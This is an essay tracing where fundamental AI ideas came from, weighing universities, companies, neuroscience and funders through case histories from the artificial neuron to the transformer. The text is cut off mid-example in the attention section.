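# Where fundamental ideas in AI come from: companies, universities and neuroscience

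## What counts as a conceptual advance, and how its source is identified

Universities, large companies, startups, non-profit institutes and groups that study the brain have all contributed ideas to the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people now use. There is a good deal of evidence about which of them contributed the most important ideas and which is likeliest to contribute the next, but no settled answer. A common account is that universities had the ideas and companies then took over. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version of this account, in which generative AI and its intellectual foundations first appeared in universities and industry now dominates research at the frontier. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026), which compares papers and patents on language processing, treats it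 as unresolved whether company research is less novel than academic research.

Governments are already spending money based on beliefs about where fundamental ideas in AI come from. In March 2026 the British government announced an AI laboratory that would "rethink how AI tools are built, rather than simply scaling up existing systems", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation* (2026). By June the plan had become two laboratories, one under University College London and one under Oxford. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, raised the budget from £40 million to as much as £60 million, though each laboratory starts with only about £8 million and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. The London laboratory will include neuroscientists. Jakob Foerster, who leads the Oxford one, argues that Britain cannot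 win by outspending the largest technology companies on data and computing power, and should look for new ways for machines to learn. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) states a similar aim, calling for priority investment in research that could discover "new and transformative paradigms".

This also matters to forecasters. Those who think that larger versions of present methods will be enough can forecast AI from the supply of chips and electricity, but those who think an idea is missing have to guess who will have it and when.

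### The technical terms

A neural network is a calculation made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x are the inputs, the w are the weights, b is the constant and f is the curve. The weights and constants hold everything the network has learned.

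Training usually starts from random weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change that error. Every weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error, w ← w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η sets the step size. This process repeats many times. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an existing text, so nobody has to write out the right answers by hand.

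Reinforcement learning suits problems where nobody supplies the right answer but the result can be scored, for example by whether a game is won or a program passes its tests. The system tries actions and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

The transformer, a network design from 2017, underlies today's large language models. Its central part is attention. For each word, the network calculates how relevant every other word is to it and mixes in information from those words in proportion. Many earlier language networks processed text one word at a time, but a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

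Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training a transformer takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so doubling both the number of weights and the amount of text quadruples the compute.

### Ideas, engineering and scale

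A conceptual advance is a new idea about how to build or train AI systems that later work depends on. This definition excludes clever ideas that nobody builds on and successes that come from scaling up or improving a known method.

The convolutional network is a clear example of a conceptual advance. Instead of learning separate weights for each part of an image, the network learns one small set of weights (to detect edges, say) and applies it everywhere. More computers alone would not have produced that idea, and researchers built on it for decades. They later moved the training of such networks onto graphics chips, which mattered enormously but was an engineering advance, because the same calculation just ran much faster. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) is an example of scaling. It kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 (2019) but had 175 billion weights, while the largest GPT-2 had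 1.5 billion.

People disagree about whether GPT-3's abilities count as a conceptual advance. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could attempt a task it hadn't been specifically trained for. That helped change how people build AI systems. They now train one general model and give it instructions, instead of training a separate model for each job. In the Action Plan, the US government calls large language models and generative AI "a paradigm shift in the science of AI". A sceptic could argue that the transformer and next-word prediction already existed, and that the rest came from making the model bigger. It helps a little to consider the parts separately. The transformer is a conceptual advance, the extra weights are scale, and the practice of instructing one general model looks like an idea about how to build things. But if people could only discover that practice by scaling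 up, more of the credit belongs to whoever paid for the compute, which changes the tally between universities and companies.

### Kinds of source

The possible sources are universities, company laboratories (from Bell Labs to Google DeepMind), startups, non-profit institutes, groups that take their ideas from neuroscience and, more recently, AI systems themselves. Public funders also belong in the comparison, although they mostly fund research done by others.

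These categories overlap heavily. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, built the perceptron, an early neural network, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy, so neuroscience enthusiasts and defenders of public funding can both claim it. DeepMind was a startup until Google bought it in 2014, so the same people count as startup researchers in 2013 and Google researchers in 2015. The least bad rule is to assign a piece of work to the institution where its authors were working at the time, and to record the funder and the source of inspiration separately.

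A well-known diagram in the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) shows university research, most of it federally funded, and industry research as separate tracks, with arrows in both directions for the ideas, people and software that passed between them. The committee chose the arrows as representative examples, so the diagram shows that these exchanges happened but not how much went in each direction.

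### Three stages of one idea

In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that discovery is not a single act, as asking who discovered something assumes. It means recognising both that something exists and what it is, which takes time and can take several people. His example was oxygen. Carl Scheele was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley collected it in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide, then in 1775 for ordinary air with less phlogiston (the substance that chemists then believed burning released). Antoine Lavoisier, perhaps with hints from Priestley, concluded by 1777 that it was a distinct gas and a main constituent of the atmosphere, though he continued to hold a theory of it that chemists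 later dropped.

Much the same happens with ideas in AI, so it pays to ask three questions about each one:

- **First statement:** what is the earliest known publication that sets out the idea?
- **Working demonstration:** which result first persuaded other researchers that it works?
- **Adoption at scale:** when, and through whom, did it become standard in the leading systems?

Three different institutions can originate, develop and sell an idea, and the idea need not move from university to company. The National Academies give the example of virtual machines, software that lets one computer behave like several. Industry researchers worked on them in the 1960s so that many users could share a single machine. Academic researchers reinvented them in the 1990s for microprocessors, and that work became a foundation of cloud computing, which companies sell. The same report describes neural networks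 as an old idea that revived once better algorithms, more training data and far more computing power had arrived.

The stages also require different resources. One person can produce a first statement with pen and paper. A persuasive demonstration may need data and compute that the originator never had, and adoption at scale needs an organisation that runs leading systems. Universities are therefore likely to look better at the first stage and companies at the last, even if their researchers are equally inventive. The common account of universities as originators and companies as dominant compares universities' first statements with companies' adoption at scale.

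Applying these criteria still requires judgement. "Persuaded other researchers" is a matter of degree, and the date of an idea's first statement moves earlier as historians find older papers or loosen the definition of the idea. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that the first neural network was the method of least squares, published by Adrien-Marie Legendre in 1805, because fitting a line is mathematically equivalent to a very simple network without the curve f. The equivalence is real, but by that standard hardly any later idea about neural networks would count as new.

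### Where credit goes astray

Several people may have the same idea independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that there are thousands of such cases in the history of science. He argued that they suggest discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking at the problem. If he is right, having an idea first is only weak evidence that a person was indispensable to it.

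Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathered studies that tried to measure how often it happens, which lists of famous coincidences cannot show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% reported that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through, the risk per project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where teams deposit protein models in a database before publication, two economists found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. Clancy then asked what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If others have a constant chance p per year of publishing the idea, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is (1 − p)²⁰, which is between 54% and 67% when p is 2–3%, and 12% when p is 10%.

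The 10% figure for important ideas is Clancy's illustration, and nobody measured it. There is evidence for the direction, though. Proteins that looked important in advance drew many more teams, and the busiest group received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median. Clancy concludes that the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect. None of these data come from AI, but if the same pattern holds there, an institution that works on an unfashionable method is harder to replace than one that is first to a result many others are pursuing. A simple list of firsts would not show this difference.

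Credit also tends to go to whoever made an idea popular. Several people invented backpropagation before the 1986 paper that made it famous, and that paper did not cite the earliest of them. Studies that follow citations tend to find the populariser, which helps to date the working demonstration but is misleading about where the idea was first stated.

Researchers' moves between universities and companies also make it harder to identify where an idea came from. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new doctorates now go straight into industry, and reports strong growth in papers with both company and university authors. A paper from a company laboratory may rest on five years of doctoral training, but the address line shows only the employer. Moves from companies to universities make attribution just as difficult. According to the National Research Council's *Furthering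 America's Research Enterprise* (2014), Charles Townes took a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, worked at Bell Labs, and then became a professor at Columbia University. He built the laser's microwave forerunner there with two colleagues in 1953, while others at Columbia said it was a waste of the university's money. Under the rule above, the invention counts as Columbia's, although nobody knows how much of it Townes owed to Bell Labs.

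Finally, a company may never publish an idea, because secrecy protects its commercial lead. Kuhn set Scheele's work aside because it appeared too late to affect the history he was describing. Dating ideas by their first publication excludes secret company work for the same reason. This is the only workable convention, but it biases the record against companies.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

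Case histories follow one idea through its papers and people, and they are the only evidence that can separate all three stages. They are also the easiest to bias, as two American studies from the 1960s show. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapons systems and other military equipment and identified 710 research events behind them, looking only at work since the Second World War. It classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. The National Science Foundation, which funds research without a practical mission, then commissioned a study called TRACES. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and attributed about 70% of events to non-mission research, which peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation. Each result suited its sponsor's funding interests, and the same article points out that the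 Foundation's case for funding would have been weaker had Hindsight been right. The article also defends Hindsight against the view that a longer window is automatically sounder. The two studies also differed in what they traced and how they classified it, so the window cannot explain the whole gap. Still, a history of AI that starts in 2017 will assign credit very differently from one that starts in 1943. Case histories of neuroscience's influence must also establish whether the researchers took an idea from the brain or noticed the resemblance afterwards.

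Citation studies cover thousands of papers at once and can compare universities with companies on equal terms, but they measure attention. Counts of models, compute and researchers show who can demonstrate an idea or adopt it at scale, but not who came up with it. Experiments test ideas more directly. Researchers train models with and without a given method and calculate the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old one. This measures an idea's effect, but researchers still have to trace where the idea came from.

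Analyzing the text of papers can show whether a field is crowding into fewer topics, but not whether the topics it abandoned would have been fruitful. The record of startups shows how unusual methods fare under financial and time pressure, provided that failures are counted along with survivors. Tests of AI systems as researchers allow something close to a controlled experiment, but a conceptual advance is by definition something later work depends on, and that work takes time to appear. Expert judgement is the only kind of evidence that addresses the future directly, though most of the experts work for one of the institutions being compared.

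## Case histories of neural networks before 2013

The neural networks that became dominant in AI after 2012 are based on ideas that researchers, most of them at universities, published between 1943 and 1997. Company laboratories helped develop some of these ideas but played a larger role in applying them. Several of the funders thought they were paying for something else.

### The artificial neuron and the perceptron

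In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the nerve cell. McCulloch was a neuroscientist in the psychiatry department of the University of Illinois medical college, and Pitts was a self-taught logician of about twenty at the University of Chicago. A McCulloch-Pitts neuron is either on or off. It adds up weighted signals from other neurons and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs of weight 1, it computes "and" if the threshold is 2 and "or" if the threshold is 1. A negative weight lets a neuron compute "not", so a network of these neurons can evaluate any logical expression. The work needed no equipment and very little money.

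The model lacked a practical way to learn its weights from examples. The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested part of an answer in 1949, proposing that the connection between two neurons strengthens if they are repeatedly active together. Rosenblatt then built learning into a machine, the perceptron, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron* dates the US Office of Naval Research's support for it to July 1957. Cornell owned the laboratory, and Communications of the ACM describes it as a university lab, but it was in Buffalo, far from the campus, and was funded largely by military contracts.

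Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron had a 20 × 20 grid of photocells, wired at random to a middle layer of units. Only the weights from the middle layer to the output could change. When the machine gave a wrong answer, it raised or lowered the weights on the active connections. Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds weights that classify every example correctly, if such weights exist.

For many functions, no choice of weights lets a single threshold unit give the right output. One example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the unit must fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, where each input is 1 if on and 0 if off. Either input alone must make it fire, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when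 both inputs are on, but XOR requires it to stay off. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT made limits of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

An extra unit between input and output solves the problem. It detects when both inputs are on and feeds the output with a weight of −2, which cancels the unwanted case. Such a unit is easy to set up by hand, but nobody in Rosenblatt's circle had a reliable method for a machine to learn the weights of these hidden units. Rosenblatt tried using rules of thumb to send error signals backwards, and used the term "back-propagating". Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford spent years on the same problem and gave up.

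### How backpropagation works

A network with one input, two hidden units and one output is small enough to work through by hand. Each unit applies the smooth curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) instead of switching on or off. The input is x = 1 and the correct output is d = 1. The weights into the hidden units are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the weights from the hidden units to the output are v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, and there are no added constants.

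The forward pass gives the network's answer and its error:

- h₁ = σ(0) = 0.500 and h₂ = σ(1) = 0.731
- y = σ(0.500 − 0.731) = σ(−0.231) = 0.442
- E = ½(y − d)² = ½(−0.558)² = 0.155

The backward pass uses the chain rule from calculus. If a weight affects the error through a series of steps, its total effect is the product of the effects of each step. The slope of σ at any point is its value times one minus its value, so:

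- at the output, δ = (y − d) × y(1 − y) = −0.558 × 0.247 = −0.138
- for the output weights, ∂E/∂v₁ = δh₁ = −0.069 and ∂E/∂v₂ = δh₂ = −0.101
- for the first hidden weight, ∂E/∂w₁ = δ × v₁ × h₁(1 − h₁) × x = −0.138 × 1 × 0.250 × 1 = −0.034
- for the second hidden weight, ∂E/∂w₂ = δ × v₂ × h₂(1 − h₂) × x = −0.138 × (−1) × 0.197 × 1 = +0.027

The error therefore falls if w₁ rises and w₂ drops. This makes sense because the second hidden unit pushes the output down, and the output is too low. Moving every weight against its slope with a step size of 1 gives w₁ = 0.034, w₂ = 0.973, v₁ = 1.069 and v₂ = −0.899. The output is now 0.473 and the error is 0.139.

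Backpropagation calculates δ once and reuses it for every weight further back, so each update takes only one backward pass. The alternative is to change one weight slightly, rerun the network to measure the effect on the error, and repeat this for every other weight. NETtalk, a network from the mid-1980s that learned to read English aloud, had 18,629 weights, so this method would have taken 18,629 extra runs for each update.

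The method also fails with McCulloch-Pitts neurons. Their output is either off or on, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Every product in the chain is therefore zero or undefined.

### Who invented it

By the early 1960s, control engineers were using a close relative of backpropagation to plan the paths of aircraft and rockets. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general algorithm in a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki in 1970. The thesis, written in Finnish, was about how rounding errors build up in long computer calculations and did not mention neural networks. Linnainmaa published a paper in English in 1976. The essay *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on long interviews with the main participants, found almost no citations of the thesis before the 2010s and concludes that Linnainmaa was first but that later work did not derive from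 his.

Paul Werbos, a Harvard doctoral student, arrived at backpropagation around 1971 while trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. As Werbos tells it, the thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later said it was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. Werbos took it to Marvin Minsky, who replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and would not get involved. The political scientist Karl Deutsch eventually sponsored a thesis that used the method to fit a model of nationalism, and Werbos graduated in 1974. A working version went into statistical software at MIT, in a project that reported to the Defense Department. Werbos did not publish an application to neural networks until 1982. This account is Werbos's own recollection from two decades later, but Laveen Kanal, a pattern-recognition researcher, has confirmed that Werbos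 handed him the thesis in 1975 and that it got buried on his desk.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single layer. Geoffrey Hinton, who was working with him, argued that it wouldn't work. Hinton preferred his own method, the Boltzmann machine, and returned to backpropagation only after failing for more than a year to make the Boltzmann machine learn well. None of Hinton's students would write the backpropagation program, partly because they thought real neurons could not send each other decimal numbers, so Hinton wrote it himself over a weekend.

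*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave examples of hidden units learning something useful, which the earlier versions of back-propagation lacked. One network had to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its midpoint, which no network without a hidden layer can do. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, it found a solution with only two hidden units. The weights on each side of the midpoint were in the ratio 1:2:4, with opposite signs on the two sides, so only symmetrical patterns cancelled out.

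Another network learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 12 kinds of relationship. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. Four test cases are very few, but the network's internal representations were more persuasive. One hidden unit had come to represent a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although the input specified neither. This meant that a network could learn its own description of a problem.

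When the 2019 Honda Prize credited Hinton with work on backpropagation, Jürgen Schmidhuber objected. Hinton replied in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Linnainmaa first stated the algorithm, Werbos connected it to neural networks, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated that it worked. They also noted in their paper that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants, which fits Merton's view that independent discovery is common. With so many inventors, no single institution was necessary for the idea, but for fifteen years few people were willing to run the experiments.

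The delay was partly due to computers, which Minsky later said were perhaps too slow and expensive in 1970. It was also partly due to biology, which is awkward for people who expect the brain to supply the next idea. Biology had inspired neural networks, but the belief that real neurons are strictly on or off then led researchers to avoid the smooth activation functions that make training possible. Widrow, Werbos and Hinton all describe versions of this belief.

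### Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and the Nobel Prize

Physicists came to neural networks through the study of magnets. Each atom in a magnetic material acts as a tiny magnet and influences the others, and the material settles into a low-energy state. By the early 1970s, Shun'ichi Amari in Japan and several others had applied similar mathematics to networks. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) presented the version that caught on. John Hopfield held posts at both the California Institute of Technology and Bell Laboratories.

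A Hopfield network can recover a whole stored pattern from a damaged part. It stores patterns by strengthening the connection between two units by 1 for each pattern in which they agree and weakening it by 1 for each in which they differ, much as Hebb had proposed. To recall a pattern, the network starts from the damaged one and updates its units in random order, switching each on if the weighted sum of the others' signals is positive. Hopfield defined an energy, E = −½ΣTᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ, where Vᵢ is the state of unit i and Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and showed that no update can increase it. The network therefore moves to lower energy until it stops, usually at a stored pattern.

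In Hopfield's simulations of a network with 30 units and five memories, a starting state that differed from a memory in at most five units led to that memory more than 90% of the time. But the network's capacity was poor, and errors became severe when it stored more than about 0.15 memories per unit, or 15 memories for 100 units.

Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a former doctoral student of Hopfield's, turned this memory into a learning machine. *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* (Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1983) was a conference paper describing the Boltzmann machine, and *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) gave the full account. The researchers were at Carnegie-Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities. Each unit switches on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE is how much the network's energy falls if the unit is on rather than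 off, and T acts as a temperature. This randomness can help the network escape a poor solution. Hidden units let it represent patterns that no pair of visible units could capture.

The Boltzmann machine's learning rule is simple. Each weight changes in proportion to p − p′, where p is how often the two units it connects are on together while the network is processing data, and p′ is how often they are on together while it runs freely. Unlike backpropagation, this rule needs only information available at the connection, and Hinton thought for a time that it must be how the brain learns. But measuring both frequencies requires long simulations, and Ackley and colleagues conceded that the algorithm was "very slow".

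The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) announced that Hopfield and Hinton had received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". It features the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine, not backpropagation. The Academy's longer case for the award, *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), adds that in 2006 Hinton's group used a simplified Boltzmann machine to set the starting weights of many-layered networks, which many researchers had thought impossible to train. The group set the weights one layer at a time, and backpropagation then adjusted those weights.

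According to the same document, the original Boltzmann machine was of limited use, and other methods later replaced the 2006 procedure. Today's language models contain neither a Hopfield network nor a Boltzmann machine. The physics prize is therefore decent evidence that physics helped revive the field, but weaker evidence that it supplied the components now in use. The prize also shows how easily credit moves between institutions, since the announcement lists Hopfield at Princeton and Hinton at Toronto, although both did their 1982–85 work elsewhere.

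### The LSTM

Backpropagation works poorly on long sequences because the error signal shrinks as it travels back. A recurrent network feeds its own output back in as it moves along a sequence, so it behaves like a layered network with one layer per step. As in the worked example, each step back through a σ unit multiplies the error signal by a slope of at most 0.25. With weights of 1, the signal shrinks at least a million-fold over ten steps, so the network can't learn that an early word matters to a late one.

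Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, written in German and supervised by Schmidhuber. In 1997 the two published a remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM). Its units contain a cell that carries its content forward by addition, c(now) = c(before) + new input. The slope from one step to the next is then exactly 1, so multiplying the slopes over a thousand steps still gives 1. Learned "gates" control what enters and leaves the cell, and a later version added a gate for forgetting. By 1997 Schmidhuber had moved to IDSIA, a small institute in Lugano, and the DFG, Germany's public research funder, supported the work.

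The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences counts the LSTM among the successes of the 1990s, although few people were persuaded by it at the time. The tests in the 1997 paper were artificial puzzles, though some required the network to retain information for more than 1,000 steps. LSTM networks won handwriting-recognition contests in 2009, and Hinton's Toronto group reported strong results with them in speech recognition in 2013. Google adopted them for speech recognition in 2015 and for translation in 2016, nearly twenty years after the paper. The more efficient transformer replaced them in language models soon afterwards.

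### ImageNet and AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, started the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs because she believed computer vision researchers had neglected data in favour of algorithms. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings that the psychologist George Miller had begun at Princeton, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to check the labels. They published the first version, with 3.2 million images, in 2009. The National Science Foundation and several companies, including Google and Microsoft, had given grants to the senior researchers.

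From 2010 an annual contest tested how well programs could sort images into 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Given five guesses per image, it missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, over 3,000 times as many as NETtalk. Training it on 1.2 million images took under a week on two graphics cards designed for video games.

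Almost none of AlexNet's parts were new. Convolutional networks and backpropagation dated from the 1980s or before, and a group at IDSIA had already won smaller image contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics cards. The Toronto group contributed dropout, which switches off random units during training to stop a network from memorising its examples. But AlexNet matters mainly as a working demonstration, which led most vision researchers to change methods within a couple of years. Google bought the newly formed company of AlexNet's three creators in 2013.

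The decisive demonstration in 2012 needed so little hardware that a university could still carry it out. But it depended on Nvidia's chips and Amazon's online workforce, which the two companies had developed for other purposes.

### Who paid while the field was unfashionable

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Minsky and Papert's book led to a break in funding for neural networks. Papert later told the story as a fairy tale, reproduced in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In it, rule-based AI wants all the research money of "Lord DARPA", named after the Pentagon's research agency, and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her neural sister. In a 1991 interview, Minsky called the DARPA story "just a myth" and said there had been no good ideas to fund.

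The sociologist Olazaran argues that the official view of the perceptron debate, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, was a result of the rise of rule-based AI, whose proponents by then controlled funding and positions. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites a naval research director's testimony that ARPA backed rule-based AI on a much larger scale than the Navy backed Rosenblatt. If so, the imbalance in support existed before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969.

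The money for neural networks came from many sources, often under other headings. The National Science Foundation part-funded Hopfield's 1982 work through a grant with the code DMR, which belongs to its materials research division. The Navy supported backpropagation through a programme for research on personnel and training, according to the report version, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985). The System Development Foundation, a private charity set up with the proceeds of a military software company, supported both backpropagation and the Boltzmann machine. Some researchers were working on other problems: Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, and Werbos had to forecast nationalism. A funder that insisted on quick results or on neural networks as a stated goal would have missed much of this work.

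Canada took a deliberate risk on neural networks. Hinton disliked the military's role in American AI and moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. In 2004, when many computer scientists regarded neural networks as a dead end, CIFAR started a programme under Hinton that brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others for regular meetings. The programme had modest funding, and its main effect was probably to keep a scattered group in contact and give its students a community. Nobody can say whether the breakthroughs of 2006 and 2012 would have happened without it.

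Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, is the strongest evidence from this period that fundamental ideas can come from companies. Hopfield worked there as well as at Caltech. The laboratory hired LeCun in 1988, and his group trained convolutional networks by backpropagation to read handwritten digits. This was the first convincing demonstration of one of the main ideas behind AlexNet, and by the mid-1990s several American banks were using the system to read cheques. Researchers at Bell Labs also developed the support-vector machine, a rival method with tidier mathematics that helped push neural networks out of fashion in the late 1990s. AT&T split up in 1996, the group dispersed, and LeCun later moved to New York University.

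### The ideas that these histories omit

This section includes only ideas that led to something. A history written in 2000 might have chosen differently, giving the support-vector machine a chapter and the LSTM a footnote. These cases show where successful ideas came from, but not how often each kind of institution succeeded. That also depends on how many ideas failed there, and nobody has counted the attempts. Suppose universities had five successes from 500 attempts and companies had two from 50. Universities would have more successes, but a company's attempt would be four times as likely to succeed.

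Some failures are on record, mainly because the people behind them were famous enough to interview. Minsky built a learning device, the "jitters machine", that estimated the effect of one parameter at a time. It never worked, and he deliberately left the report on it unpublished. Widrow's two-layer machine and Rosenblatt's own version of back-propagation also had little success. Unpublished theses and cancelled company projects are missing from the record. Company failures are probably the worst recorded, since firms have little reason to publish them.

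The table sets out the three stages for each idea, with the main known funders in brackets.

| Idea | First statement | Working demonstration | Adoption at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | 1943, universities of Illinois and Chicago | Late 1950s, perceptron, Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory (US Navy) | In every neural network, with a smoother curve |
| Perceptron learning | 1957–58, Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory (US Navy) | Mark I, same laboratory and funder | None in its original form |
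| Backpropagation | 1970, University of Helsinki; applied to neural networks by Werbos, published 1982 | 1985–86, San Diego and Carnegie-Mellon (US Navy, System Development Foundation) | Bank cheque readers in the 1990s, via Bell Labs; nearly all leading systems after 2012 |
| Hopfield network | Early 1970s, Amari and others | 1982, Caltech and Bell Labs (National Science Foundation) | None in today's leading systems |
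| Boltzmann machine | 1983, Carnegie-Mellon and Johns Hopkins (System Development Foundation by 1985) | 2006, restricted version, Toronto (CIFAR among others) | Brief use in company speech recognition around 2010–12 |
| LSTM | 1997, Munich and IDSIA (DFG) | 2009–13, Munich, IDSIA and Toronto | 2015–16, Google speech and translation |
| Deep convolutional networks trained on a very large image collection | Networks: 1989, Bell Labs (AT&T); ImageNet: 2009, Princeton (National Science Foundation, companies) | 2012, AlexNet, Toronto | From 2013, Google and other companies |

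## Case histories from attention to reasoning models

Companies hired many neural-network researchers after AlexNet. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) credits companies with most of the recent breakthroughs, such as the transformer and OpenAI's GPT models. The histories of nine ideas behind current systems fully support this view for adoption at scale and partly support it for working demonstrations. However, universities stated slightly more of the ideas first than companies did.

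### Attention in translation

In 2013 and 2014, groups at Oxford, Montreal and Google built translation systems entirely from neural networks. Typically, one network (the encoder) converted the source sentence into a list of numbers, and another (the decoder) generated the translation from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and the systems translated long sentences badly.

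Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers, hⱼ, for every source word. Before writing each output word, the decoder scores every source word for relevance, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ)

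The decoder then uses the weighted average Σαⱼhⱼ. A small network calculates the scores, and because every step is smooth, backpropagation can train it together with the rest of the model, without labels showing which French word corresponds to which English one. The trained model put weight on both words of "the man" when choosing the French article, which depends on the noun.

Attention raised the network's score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones. A longer training run, which took 252 hours on one graphics card, brought the score to 28.5. That was well short of the 33.3 of Moses, an established system that used tables of phrases. The network beat Moses only on sentences without rare words, by 36.2 to 35.6. Dzmitry Bahdanau was at Jacobs University Bremen and his two coauthors were at the Université de Montréal. Canadian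 public agencies and CIFAR supported the work.

Alex Graves, at the University of Toronto, had already used similar weights in 2013 to generate handwriting, but they could only move forwards through the text, and translation often has to reorder words. Whether or not his version counts as attention, the idea was first described at a university. Kseniase (2024), summarising a history of attention by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, says the inspiration was "cognitive processes".

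At Stanford, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried a simpler score, the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results. They also tested a "local" version that uses only a small window of source words. By 2016, Google was using attention in its production translation system. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, report that in human evaluations on simple, isolated sentences, the system made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based one it replaced. Attention had gone from a university paper to a mass-market product in two years, while the LSTM had taken nearly twenty.

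### From attention to the transformer

Google's system still used LSTMs, whose word-by-word processing wastes much of the capacity of parallel chips. Two papers from 2016 came close to a solution. *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, from the University of Edinburgh, applied attention among the words of a single text, but inside an LSTM. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues at Google dropped the recurrent network in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. Their model judged whether one sentence followed from another, and it matched the Edinburgh model's 86.3% accuracy with about a ninth as many weights. The basic version ignored word order, which was acceptable for that task but would make it useless for translation.

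Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its four authors, then proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention in translation as well. The result was the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers using learned weights: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key gives their relevance score, and the value is the information that a word passes on. Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, and d is the length of each query and key:

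attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Take the sentence "Ann hurt herself", with d = 4 and made-up numbers. To update its representation of "herself", the network calculates:

- the query for "herself": (2, 0, 2, 0)
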